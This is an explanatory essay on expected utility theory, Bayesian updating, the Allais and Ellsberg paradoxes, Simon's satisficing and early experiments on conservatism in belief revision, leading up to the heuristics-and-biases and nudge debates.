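# Heuristics and Bayesian rationality in human decisions, and the case for nudges

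## Expected utility, Bayes' rule and the kinds of uncertainty

Bayesian rationality is the standard theory of rational choice in economics and in much of philosophy. A person who meets this standard has consistent preferences, revises beliefs by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have found in experiments that people depart from this standard in regular ways. They still disagree about why, and about whether the departures are mistakes. The disagreement matters in practice because governments and employers now use such findings to design forms, menus and pension plans.

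### From expected money to expected utility

Expected utility theory grew out of the study of gambling. Mathematicians of the 1650s held that the fair price of a gamble is its average payoff. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, gives an example from the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens in which one player hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and a second player keeps whatever is in the hand he picks. Huygens valued the game at five shillings. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game for which this rule fails, and Gabriel Cramer later simplified it to coin tosses. The player wins one écu, an old French coin, if tails comes up on the first toss, two if it first comes up on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds half an écu to the average payoff, and there are infinitely many possible endings, so the average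 is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the solution that lasted, in a Latin paper of 1738. In the English translation, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), he imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. The average payoff is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000 and a rich man would do well to buy it. He argued that money should be judged by its utility to the person who receives it, and that an extra ducat adds less utility the more ducats that person already has. He assumed that the added utility is inversely proportional to existing wealth, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Under that formula, a man with 100 ducats should accept any offer above about 1,320 for the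 ticket, and only someone with more than 49,500 should pay 9,000 for it.

Insurance makes sense by the same reasoning. Bernoulli's merchant expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and the insurer wants 800 rubles. The merchant's average loss without insurance is 500 rubles, so someone who considered only average money would not buy the policy. With logarithmic utility, the merchant should insure if the rest of his fortune is below 5,043 rubles, and an insurer worth more than 14,243 rubles should sell him the policy.

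Bernoulli did not explain why a rational person should care only about average utility and not also about how widely the results are spread. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason in the 1940s, starting from preferences among gambles with known probabilities. They assumed that a person can rank any two gambles and that the rankings never run in a circle. They also assumed that, for any three outcomes in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The remaining condition is now called the independence axiom. They proved that anyone who satisfies these conditions chooses as though maximising expected utility. An observer can then work out the person's utilities from their choices. For example, if receiving nothing is assigned a utility of 0 and €1,000 a utility of 1, then €400 has a utility of 0.6 for a person who finds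 €400 for certain exactly as good as a 60% chance of €1,000.

Expected utility theory depends mostly on the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers a weekend in Rome to a weekend in Paris, and must choose between two tickets whose prizes depend on the same coin toss. One ticket gives the weekend in Rome on heads and the other gives the weekend in Paris, while both give an umbrella on tails. The axiom implies that the person should prefer the Rome ticket, because the tickets differ only if the coin lands heads. The statistician Leonard Savage called a closely related idea the sure-thing principle. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (revised edition 1972, first published 1954), he describes a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win. The businessman should therefore buy it without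 waiting for the result.

One early objection to the axiom was that a person may prefer army rations at every meal to caviar at every meal, yet like best a lottery that gives rations nine times in ten and caviar the tenth. Savage answered that the objector had confused two lotteries. If a single draw settles the whole year's diet, the person will presumably still prefer the certain rations. A fresh draw at each meal gives a mixed diet, which is a different prize. That reply seems right, because the axiom applies to prizes when the person will get only one of them. But it does not answer the harder cases that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953.

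### Savage's extension to personal probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but in most decisions they are not. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices. He described a decision as a table of acts, possible states of the world, and consequences. In his best-known example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

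| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

In an example with invented utilities, a six-egg omelet is worth 10 to the cook, a five-egg omelet 8, and no omelet 0. Washing a saucer subtracts 1, and regret over wasted eggs doesn't count. If the cook thinks the egg has probability *p* of being rotten, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 10 − 10*p*, breaking it into a saucer first 9 − 2*p*, and throwing it away 8. The bowl is best when *p* is below 1/8, the saucer when *p* is between 1/8 and 1/2, and the bin when *p* is above 1/2.

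Savage proposed to find a person's *p* by watching how they bet. Suppose a man has a brown egg and a white egg, and is offered a dollar if the one he names turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, he thinks it more likely to be good than the white one. Savage showed that a person whose choices satisfy his seven postulates acts as though they assigned every event a definite probability and maximised expected utility with those probabilities. The postulates do not require the probabilities to be accurate. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives the example of a gambler who feels lucky at roulette. She can bet on odds quite unlike those of the wheel and still satisfy all seven postulates.

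### Bayes' rule

Beliefs also have to change when evidence comes in. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of the probability that a hypothesis is true to the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true equals the probability of the evidence times the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. It also equals the probability of the hypothesis times the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, so the two products are equal. The same equation holds for the claim that the hypothesis is false. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels the probability of the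 evidence and gives the formula above.

Two bags look alike, but 70% of the chips in one are red and only 30% in the other. Someone picks a bag by tossing a fair coin and draws a red chip. Before the draw, the odds that it was the mostly red bag were 1 to 1. A red chip is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as probable from that bag as from the other, so the odds are now 7 to 3, a probability of 0.7. If the person puts the chip back, shakes the bag and draws red again, the odds rise to 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.84.

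The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. Suppose only one bag in ten is mostly red, and the person picks a bag at random. One red draw raises the odds that the bag is mostly red from 1:9 to 7:27, a probability of about 0.21. The one-in-ten figure is the base rate, which is how common something is before anyone considers the evidence in a particular case.

Bayes' rule is undisputed for events that repeat, because it amounts to counting. In a thousand rounds of the coin and the two bags, about 350 red chips come from the mostly red bag and 150 from the other, so the mostly red bag supplies about 70% of them. There is no such record for a single event, such as whether a particular operation will succeed. Binmore points out that Savage had to defend the rule for single events in another way, using the sure-thing principle. So anyone who doubts the independence axiom has some reason to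 doubt that rational people must always follow Bayes' rule.

### Certainty, risk, ambiguity and true uncertainty

Decisions differ in how much the person can know beforehand. A shopper who chooses between two loaves at marked prices decides under certainty, since each option has one known result. Someone who buys a ticket in a raffle with 10,000 tickets and one prize decides under risk, because they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Someone who bets on a horse race faces ambiguity, because they know which horses are running but cannot calculate their chances. An eighteen-year-old who chooses an occupation faces true uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, because nobody can list all the ways the choice could turn out. Many economists, including Moscati, use "uncertainty" for any case where the person does not know the probabilities.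 Moscati's example is a patient deciding on surgery.

Savage's theory nearly removes the difference between risk and ambiguity, since a bettor who obeys his postulates bets as though each horse had a known chance of winning. Daniel Ellsberg questioned this in 1961. Savage himself did not extend the theory to true uncertainty, and he explained its limits with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" describes his theory, in which a person surveys every possible state of the world and every available plan, then settles on one plan. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" is the opposite advice. He wrote that the first proverb, taken to its logical end, would have people choose a policy for their whole lives all at once, which he called "utterly ridiculous". He thought that even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way was beyond human power.

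His theory therefore applies to what he called small worlds, simple problems that a person has isolated from the rest of life in order to consider the consequences before acting. He admitted that he could give no general rule for isolating them. A man choosing between a sedan and a convertible may treat each car as a certain outcome, although the value of the convertible depends on whether he gets his long holiday in a warm place, and the value of either car depends on whether illness in the family leaves him short of money. Savage worked out a mathematical condition under which the probabilities in a small world agree with those of the wider world around it. He could not find a practical way to check this condition, though he thought the danger of being misled was remote.

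Binmore puts more weight on this limit than Savage did. On his reading, the person in Savage's theory starts with gut feelings, works out what they would imply after every possible piece of news, adjusts them until they are consistent, and only then uses Bayes' rule. Nobody can finish those adjustments in a large world, where some news is impossible to foresee. A person who meets an event she never thought through would be foolish not to think again, and her new opinion need not be the one Bayes' rule would have produced from the old. Binmore compares economists who apply the theory everywhere to people who use flat geometry on a round earth. He accepts the theory's use in game theory, and in statistics when similar starting probabilities have worked well before.

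The bags of chips are clearly a small world, as are most laboratory tasks in this field, so the Bayesian answer is a fair standard for them on Savage's own terms. But a person who gets the bags wrong may still choose a career well, and there may be no Bayesian answer by which to judge that choice.

### How people decide, how they should, and how to help them

Much confusion in the later dispute comes from treating separate questions as one. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Friedman (1966) borrows the economist John Neville Keynes's distinction between a science of what is, a science of what ought to be, and an "art", meaning a system of rules for reaching a given end. For decisions, the corresponding questions are how people decide, how they should decide, and how to help them.

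Expected utility has served both as a description of how people decide and as advice on how they should. Moscati's lottery buyer may agree that the ticket is a bad buy and still buy it, in which case the theory describes him wrongly but still holds as advice. Savage cared mainly about the theory as advice. He used his postulates to check his own decisions and compared violating them to making a logical error.

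How people decide still bears on how they should decide. Bernoulli rejected average monetary gain as the standard for rational choice partly because prudent merchants bought insurance. Savage accepted that anyone who thinks a choice through and still prefers what the sure-thing principle forbids must give up the principle or change it. A hasty answer in an experiment therefore proves little about how people should decide, but an answer they keep after reflection and explanation is harder to dismiss.

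Advice on how to improve people's decisions requires both a view of what would be better for them and predictions about what they will do when their circumstances change. Friedman made a similar point about the minimum wage. He thought its supporters and opponents both want workers to have a living wage, but disagree about whether the law will bring it about.

### The "as if" defence

Nobody supposes that shoppers multiply utilities by probabilities, but Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions about what it is meant to explain, not by the realism of its assumptions. He gave the example of an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots well by assuming that the player knows the mathematics of angles and forces and calculates instantly. The player does neither, but would not be an expert without some way of reaching nearly the same result.

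Evidence that people do not calculate expected utilities does not refute Friedman's defence, because he never claimed that they do. He did say that economists should reject a hypothesis if experience contradicts its predictions often, or more often than those of a rival. By that rule, experiments in which people make choices that contradict the theory's predictions count against it, and they count for more if another theory predicts the choices better.

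The billiard player is also a favourable case because he has played thousands of shots, sees at once where each ball goes, and would not be called an expert if he kept missing. People choose a mortgage or a cancer treatment only a few times in their lives and may never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

Savage also noticed that the theory can be made to fit any behaviour if enough motives are added. A pilot who risks his life in a stunt seems to violate it, until someone adds that he wanted to convince his colleagues of his courage. Savage knew of no firm rule for deciding when such additions make the theory empty. He conceded that many of its factual predictions are plainly false, but thought it could still be useful as a crude guide in some areas. Economists have largely taken the same view. Moscati notes that expected utility remains the main model in finance and game theory,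 despite the experimental evidence against it.

Two research programmes grew out of that evidence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky attributed the departures to heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information and so produce biases, or systematic departures from the Bayesian standard. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues answered that simple rules often suit the environments in which people use them, above all under true uncertainty, where there may be no Bayesian answer. The dispute reached public policy through nudges, changes in the way options are presented that steer people without removing any option or materially changing incentives. Some on Gigerenzer's side argue that nudges rest on too low a view of human judgement. In *Heuristics and Public Policy*, Dhami, al-Nowaihi and Sunstein (2019) accept that people decide with a toolkit of heuristics, but maintain that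 the evidence contradicts Bayesian rationality. They reply that recent objections to nudges, based on the usefulness of certain heuristics, come from "serious misunderstandings". Sunstein, a legal scholar, is one of the originators of the idea of nudging, so the paper also defends his own work.

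## 1953–1961: Allais, Ellsberg and Simon challenge the standard

The modern form of expected utility theory was less than ten years old when Maurice Allais attacked its independence axiom in 1953. He published two pairs of gambles and argued that a prudent person would choose among them in a way that the axiom forbids. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, though later writers usually give them as $1 million and $5 million (e.g. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*).

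The first choice is between A, which pays $1 million for certain, and B, which gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between C, an 11% chance of $1 million, and D, a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose A and D, taking the certain million in the first choice and the larger prize in the second, where both options will probably pay nothing.

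No one who maximises expected utility can choose this way. Writing u for utility, a person who prefers A to B has

u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0).

A person who prefers D to C has

0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m).

So 0.11u(1m) would have to be both greater and smaller than the same quantity. This contradiction holds for any utilities, so assuming that the person is very cautious or very rich does not remove it.

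### Savage's reply and the argument over mistakes

Savage was one of the people who chose as Allais expected. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he admits that he first preferred the equivalents of A and D, with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million, and that he still felt drawn to them. He then imagined a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets. With the dollar prizes used above, it looks like this:

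| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, A pays the same as B and C pays the same as D, so the choice within each pair makes no difference. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B to D. Savage asked himself which option he would want if he knew that one of those eleven tickets would win. He chose the smaller, certain prize, so he changed his second choice from D to C and wrote that he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man who orders a radio with a new car because the extra cost looks trifling beside the car's price, then realises that he would never pay so much for a radio if he already owned the car.

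Allais thought the table left out how the possible results of a gamble affect one another's value. He noted that a 1% chance of winning nothing matters a great deal when it spoils a certainty, but little in the second pair, where winning nothing is likely anyway. Counting "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing" would make the choice of A and D consistent with expected utility. But this is the same move as giving Savage's stunt pilot an extra motive, and it can excuse almost any choice.

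A better argument for Savage's side splits the second choice into two stages. The person first has an 89% chance of going home with nothing. Otherwise, they choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Seen from the start, these options are the same as C and D. Anyone who plans to take D but prefers a certain million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million will want to abandon that plan on reaching the second stage. They must either break their plan or find a way to bind themselves to it.

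Whether people accept this kind of reasoning is partly an empirical question. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave a small group of students an Allais problem, then showed them written arguments for both positions and let them choose again. The number who violated Savage's principle did not fall. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a different result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked people which of several axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then had them choose between gambles and pointed out any conflicts. Many people wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to fit. Some Allais choices are therefore mistakes by the chooser's own standard, but others survive reflection, and by Savage's own test those count against the principle.

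### How robust the Allais pattern is

How often people choose A and D depends on the numbers and on how the experimenter presents them. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". According to their companion article, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022), the Allais pattern clearly outnumbered the opposite one, B and C, in 38 of the experiments (47%). The opposite pattern was clearly more common in 16 (20%), and neither was clearly ahead in 27 (33%).

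People show the Allais pattern more often when the prizes are large and imaginary. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, whose study was one of those Blavatskyy and colleagues used, put the gambles to a representative sample of Dutch people. When the top prize was an imaginary sum worth over $5 million, 34% chose A and D. When it was worth about $28, 15% did so with imaginary money and 19% with real money. Paying people made little difference at small stakes, so the size of the prize seems to have mattered more than whether it was real. But experimenters do not hand out millions, so nobody knows how people would choose with real prizes that large.

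Presentation also matters a great deal. In a 1989 study by John Conlisk, 44% of 236 people chose A and D when they saw the gambles in the usual form, but only 11% of another 212 did so when the gambles were broken into steps. This result favours Savage, since people mostly stopped making the Allais choices when they could see how the gambles were built. The split of the probabilities matters too. In Allais's example, the riskier option takes 11 points of probability from the middle prize and moves ten to the top prize and one to winning nothing. When experimenters divide the points evenly, people more often make the opposite pair of choices.

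Allais's 1953 paper contained a simpler example of the same kind, now usually called the common-ratio effect. In the version that Kahneman and Tversky made famous, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. This cannot change which option has the higher expected utility, so these choices also contradict the theory. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the effect in 85 of 143 experimental designs (59%), no clear effect in 43 (30%) and the reverse in 15 (10%). The effect was more common when the experimenter scaled the probabilities down further.

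McGranaghan, Nielsen and their co-authors argued in 2024, in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, that these counts may reflect only erratic choice. Suppose a person maximises expected utility, prefers the certain $3,000, and sometimes picks the wrong option by accident. Scaling the probabilities down brings the two options closer in expected utility, so accidents become more frequent. If this person takes the certain money 84% of the time and the 25% chance of $3,000 only 60% of the time, and the errors are independent, the common-ratio pattern will appear in about 34% of cases and the reverse in about 10%. An experimenter would report a strong effect even though the person has no such preference. The researchers therefore asked 900 people for the amounts of money that would make two options equally good to them, a method that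 should be less open to this problem. They found no systematic effect.

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) answered that the valuations have their own biases, and proposed a stricter test of choices. In the usual models, random error can push choices towards an even split, but it cannot make most people choose the option they like less. So they count a violation only if most people take the certain money in one pair and most take the riskier option in the other. By that test, 41% of the 143 designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 team's own data, each figure is 10%.

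The low figure partly reflects the choice of numbers. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who chooses by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 alternative to expected utility, in 3,645 versions of the problem. Only 383 of them, about 10%, produced the common-ratio pattern. When one option is much better than the other, people choose it under either theory, so an experiment that uses a wide range of numbers will rarely detect the pattern. Their majority test can still give a false result when people make certain kinds of error. If two-thirds of people prefer the safer option in both pairs but choose at random in the harder pair, the majority will switch to the riskier option even though everyone's preferences satisfy the axiom.

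Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, used a method that assumes much less about errors. They had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices eleven times, for real money, and recorded how long every choice took. People tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. Suppose a student picked the certain money within two seconds at least as often as the gamble, and the same holds for every other length of time. Then, if random errors average out to zero, the student must really prefer the certain money. The researchers could infer a preference in almost 90% of cases. Among students whose preferences they could infer, between 9% and 14% preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, and between 52% and 65% did so once the probabilities had been scaled down. The original Allais pattern was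 weaker and appeared in two of three sets of gambles.

The broadest search so far is a 2026 experiment in which McGranaghan and colleagues tested 20 combinations of probabilities on 2,102 people recruited online. They found both of Allais's effects near the classic numbers, but over much of the remaining range the common-ratio effect was modest and the original Allais pattern reversed. So expected utility fails as a description of choice, as Dhami, al-Nowaihi and Sunstein maintain, and random error does not explain all of the failure. But the popular lesson that people overvalue certainty comes from a narrow set of problems and predicts choices poorly outside that set.

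### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's gambles have known probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, asked how people choose when the probabilities are unknown. In his example, an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person can win $100 by betting on either red or black, and most people prefer red. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most prefer "black or yellow".

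Each bet pays either $100 or nothing, so a person who follows Savage's theory simply picks the bet more likely to win. Preferring red to black means

P(red) > P(black).

Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

and removing P(yellow) from both sides gives

P(black) > P(red).

For both choices to maximize expected utility, red would have to be both more and less probable than black. A dislike of ambiguity can explain the choices, because red wins on exactly 30 balls and "black or yellow" on exactly 60, while the number of winning balls for the other two bets is unknown.

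Ellsberg's result challenges Bayesian rationality more deeply than Allais's. A person who makes the Allais choices may still have sound probabilities, but no set of probabilities fits the usual choices from Ellsberg's urn, and Bayes' rule can't be applied without a starting probability.

Ellsberg tried the bets informally on colleagues, including several leading decision theorists, and asked them to reconsider their choices in light of the axioms. Some changed their minds, but others who had been committed to the axioms wanted to keep their choices. Ellsberg reported that Savage was in the second group when last asked.

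Howard Raiffa, a statistician who defended the axioms, replied that people can remove the ambiguity for free by tossing a coin. Suppose a person may choose whether to bet on black or yellow. If they toss a fair coin to decide, their chance of winning is exactly one in three whatever the urn contains, because half of the sixty black and yellow balls is thirty. This is the same chance as betting on red. The toss also removes the suspicion that somebody filled the urn to cheat them, so they have little reason to pay extra for red. The argument doesn't apply when the person has to bet on black, and in real decisions a coin toss often can't remove the ambiguity.

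In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory of ambiguity aversion in which a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by its worst case. In Ellsberg's urn, the worst case is no winning balls for black and 30 for "red or yellow", while "black or yellow" always has 60. Such a person bets on red over black, and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as most people do. Whether this caution is irrational is much harder to settle than in Allais's case, because the person has made no arithmetic error. The information that would fix the probabilities does not exist.

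Ambiguity aversion is common but far from universal. Stephen Dimmock and three colleagues put Ellsberg-style questions to more than 3,000 Americans in *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice Puzzles* (2016). They classed 52% as averse to ambiguity, 38% as attracted to it and 10% as indifferent. A 2015 review of the experiments by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen found aversion mainly when people have a moderate or high chance of a gain. When gains are unlikely, and often when people face losses, they tend to prefer the ambiguous option. *Is it All Connected?* reports an experiment in which people who disliked risk more also tended to have a greater dislike of ambiguity and of lotteries whose prizes are tickets in another lottery. These three dislikes seem to be related, although a strong dislike of risk cannot by itself produce Ellsberg's choices, because every bet has the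 same two prizes.

### Simon and satisficing

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, raised a more basic objection. While Allais and Ellsberg asked whether people's preferences satisfy the axioms, Simon asked whether a person could carry out the procedure the theory describes, which means listing every option and consequence, attaching probabilities and utilities, and finding the maximum. He thought nobody could do this for most decisions. In 1947 he wrote of "limits" to rationality, and by 1957 he was calling it "bounded". Hortal (2023), in *Bounded Rationality*, attributes the change to a wish for a more positive term, since people with little time and computing power can still reach sensible decisions.

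Simon set out his alternative in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and soon afterwards named it satisficing. A person decides what would be good enough, which Simon called an aspiration level, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. They raise the level if good options turn up easily and lower it if nothing suitable appears. Simon's example was a man selling his house, who sets a price each day and sells if an offer reaches it. The seller does not need to know what offers will come later or compare all of them.

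Simon later distinguished two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it is the best way of reaching a person's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from a sensible way of deciding. A doctor who orders the right tests but still misses a rare disease has been procedurally rational. Judging a procedure requires looking at both the mind and its surroundings, which Simon compared to the two blades of scissors. The house seller's rule depends on how many buyers there are and how much they vary, as well as on what he can remember and work out.

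### When good enough is also best

Satisficing sometimes gives exactly the best result. Suppose a seller receives offers that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and waiting for each offer costs 0.02. If she would accept an offer of *t*, the average gain from waiting for one more is (1 − *t*)²/2. This takes into account both her chance of beating *t* and the amount by which she would beat it. She should wait as long as that gain is above 0.02, and stop when the two are equal:

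(1 − *t*)² = 0.04, so *t* = 0.8.

The best possible policy is therefore to take the first offer of 0.8 or more, which is satisficing with the right aspiration level. Setting it higher or lower costs money:

| Accept the first offer of at least | Average number of offers | Average price accepted | Average cost of waiting | Average net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
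| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

An economist watching this seller could say, as Friedman said of the billiard player, that she behaves as if she had solved the equation. But the equation requires her to know how the offers are spread. Suppose the market is poor and, unknown to her, no offer will exceed 0.5. The best threshold is then about 0.36, and a seller who holds out for 0.8 will never sell. If she starts at 0.8 and lowers her price by 0.05 after every refusal, she earns about 0.20 on average, well short of the 0.36 possible with full knowledge but better than never selling. In the good market the same habit earns about 0.77, against a possible 0.80. Lowering the price works tolerably in both markets, even if she doesn't know which one she is in.

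A Bayesian would reply that she should have started with probabilities for the different kinds of market and updated them with every offer. That is right if she can list the kinds of market and has some basis for the probabilities. Otherwise she is in a large world, to which Savage did not extend his theory. She would find it no easier to maximise while allowing for the effort of thinking, an approach that Hortal associates with the economist Thomas Sargent. She would have to know what further thought would bring before she had done it, and working that out also takes thought.

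In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin tested whether people search the way Simon described. They showed students lists of 10, 20 or 40 options, each worth an amount of money written as a short or long sum in words, such as "seven plus three minus four", so finding an option's value took effort. The students could change their selection at any time, and were paid the value of whichever option they had selected at a random moment. This gave them a reason to select the best option they had found so far, so the researchers could follow the search as it happened.

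As Simon's theory predicts, most of the students moved from worse options to better ones and stopped once they reached a certain value, even though better options remained on the list. They settled for less when the sums were harder, which is optimal when examining each option takes more effort. But they also held out for more when the list was longer, which is not optimal. If each option takes the same effort to examine, the best stopping point does not depend on the length of the list. The experiment supports satisficing as a description of how people search among options they can examine one by one, but it also shows that they do not always adjust their aspiration level optimally.

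### Is optimising computationally out of reach?

Some of Simon's followers go further and claim that optimising is impossible for any computer, and so for any brain. A shopper who wants the most valuable basket of goods for a fixed budget has about a million possible baskets with 20 goods to choose from, and about a trillion with 40. This problem is NP-hard, and so, in general, is Bayesian updating with many connected variables. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, a class called NP. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve that fast.

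NP-hardness alone does not establish the claim. An NP-hard problem has no fast general method only if P differs from NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how a computer-checked proof refuted this hypothesis in October 2026.

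Even if P differs from NP, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow without limit, and a particular case may be easy. If the shopper has €100 and prices are in whole cents, a computer can find the best of the trillion baskets in about 400,000 steps by working out the best basket for each amount from one cent upwards. Satisficing has the same difficulty, because deciding whether any basket is worth at least a given amount is as hard, in the same technical sense, as finding the best one. A satisficer saves effort by choosing an aspiration level that is easy to reach, or by lowering it when the search drags on.

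Simon's own argument still holds despite these objections because it concerns people. No shopper will carry out 400,000 steps in a supermarket aisle, whether or not P equals NP. People have too little time and memory to optimise in many ordinary decisions, and in others they cannot optimise because true uncertainty prevents anyone from writing the problem down.

According to Hortal, Simon rejected perfect rationality as the standard for judging people's choices, while the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman later kept it and called departures from it biases. Gigerenzer's later work on simple rules follows Simon here. On Simon's view, a woman who sells her house to the first buyer who meets her price has done nothing wrong just because a better offer would have come the next week. He would judge whether her way of selling was sensible, given that she could not have known about the later offer.

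## 1966–1983: Experiments on belief updating and the heuristics proposed to explain them

Simon doubted that people could carry out the calculations that Bayesian rationality requires. The psychologist Ward Edwards and his students at the University of Michigan studied a narrower question, using poker chips to test how close people's beliefs come to the right answer when they have every number that Bayes' rule needs.

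### Conservatism

Edwards's best-known example uses two bags of chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red, with the rest blue. Somebody picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, cites Edwards's report that most people put the probability of the mostly red bag at about 0.7 or 0.8. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips give

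odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1,

a probability of 0.97. A person who answers 0.7 has learned no more from all twelve chips than one red chip would justify.

Experiments with real students gave similar results. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, reported a study in which five students each saw 24 sequences of 20 draws and stated their probabilities after every chip. When Bayes' rule gave more than 0.999, they said between 0.80 and 0.90. Most of them were very consistent, and behaved as though a bag with 70% red chips held only slightly more than half. A small change to Bayes' rule described their answers well:

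odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (likelihood ratio)^*c*

With *c* = 1, this is Bayes' rule. The students' answers fit values of *c* well below 1. In the example of the twelve chips, a person with *c* = 1/4 arrives at odds of 7 to 3.

Edwards called this pattern conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966) found in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* that it was milder when each chip carried less information and did not depend on the starting probabilities. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013), first published in 1968, Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. He thought they understood what each chip meant but combined the chips incorrectly. His research received US Air Force funding, and he concluded that commanders would probably underuse their intelligence reports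 too. He recommended that experts judge what each report meant and a computer multiply their estimates.

Other researchers attributed conservatism to the way people report beliefs. In *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, Du Charme (1969) argued that people avoid stating extreme numbers. The students he tested gave answers close to Bayes' rule when the evidence was weak and too moderate when it was strong. Edwards's group had tested a related idea by asking some students for odds, which have no upper limit, and others for probabilities, which stop at 1. The students who gave odds were less conservative, but still updated much less than Bayes' rule requires. Students may also not have fully believed what the experimenter told them about the bags, in which case some caution was sensible.

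On all these accounts, people looked like cautious Bayesians, who changed their beliefs in the right direction and by orderly amounts, but by too little.

### Tversky and Kahneman's alternative

Amos Tversky had trained with Edwards, and in 1968–69 he described this research to Daniel Kahneman's graduate class at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Kahneman later recalled that he did not believe it, because he saw people jump to conclusions every day. By 1972 the two men had written that man "is not Bayesian at all".

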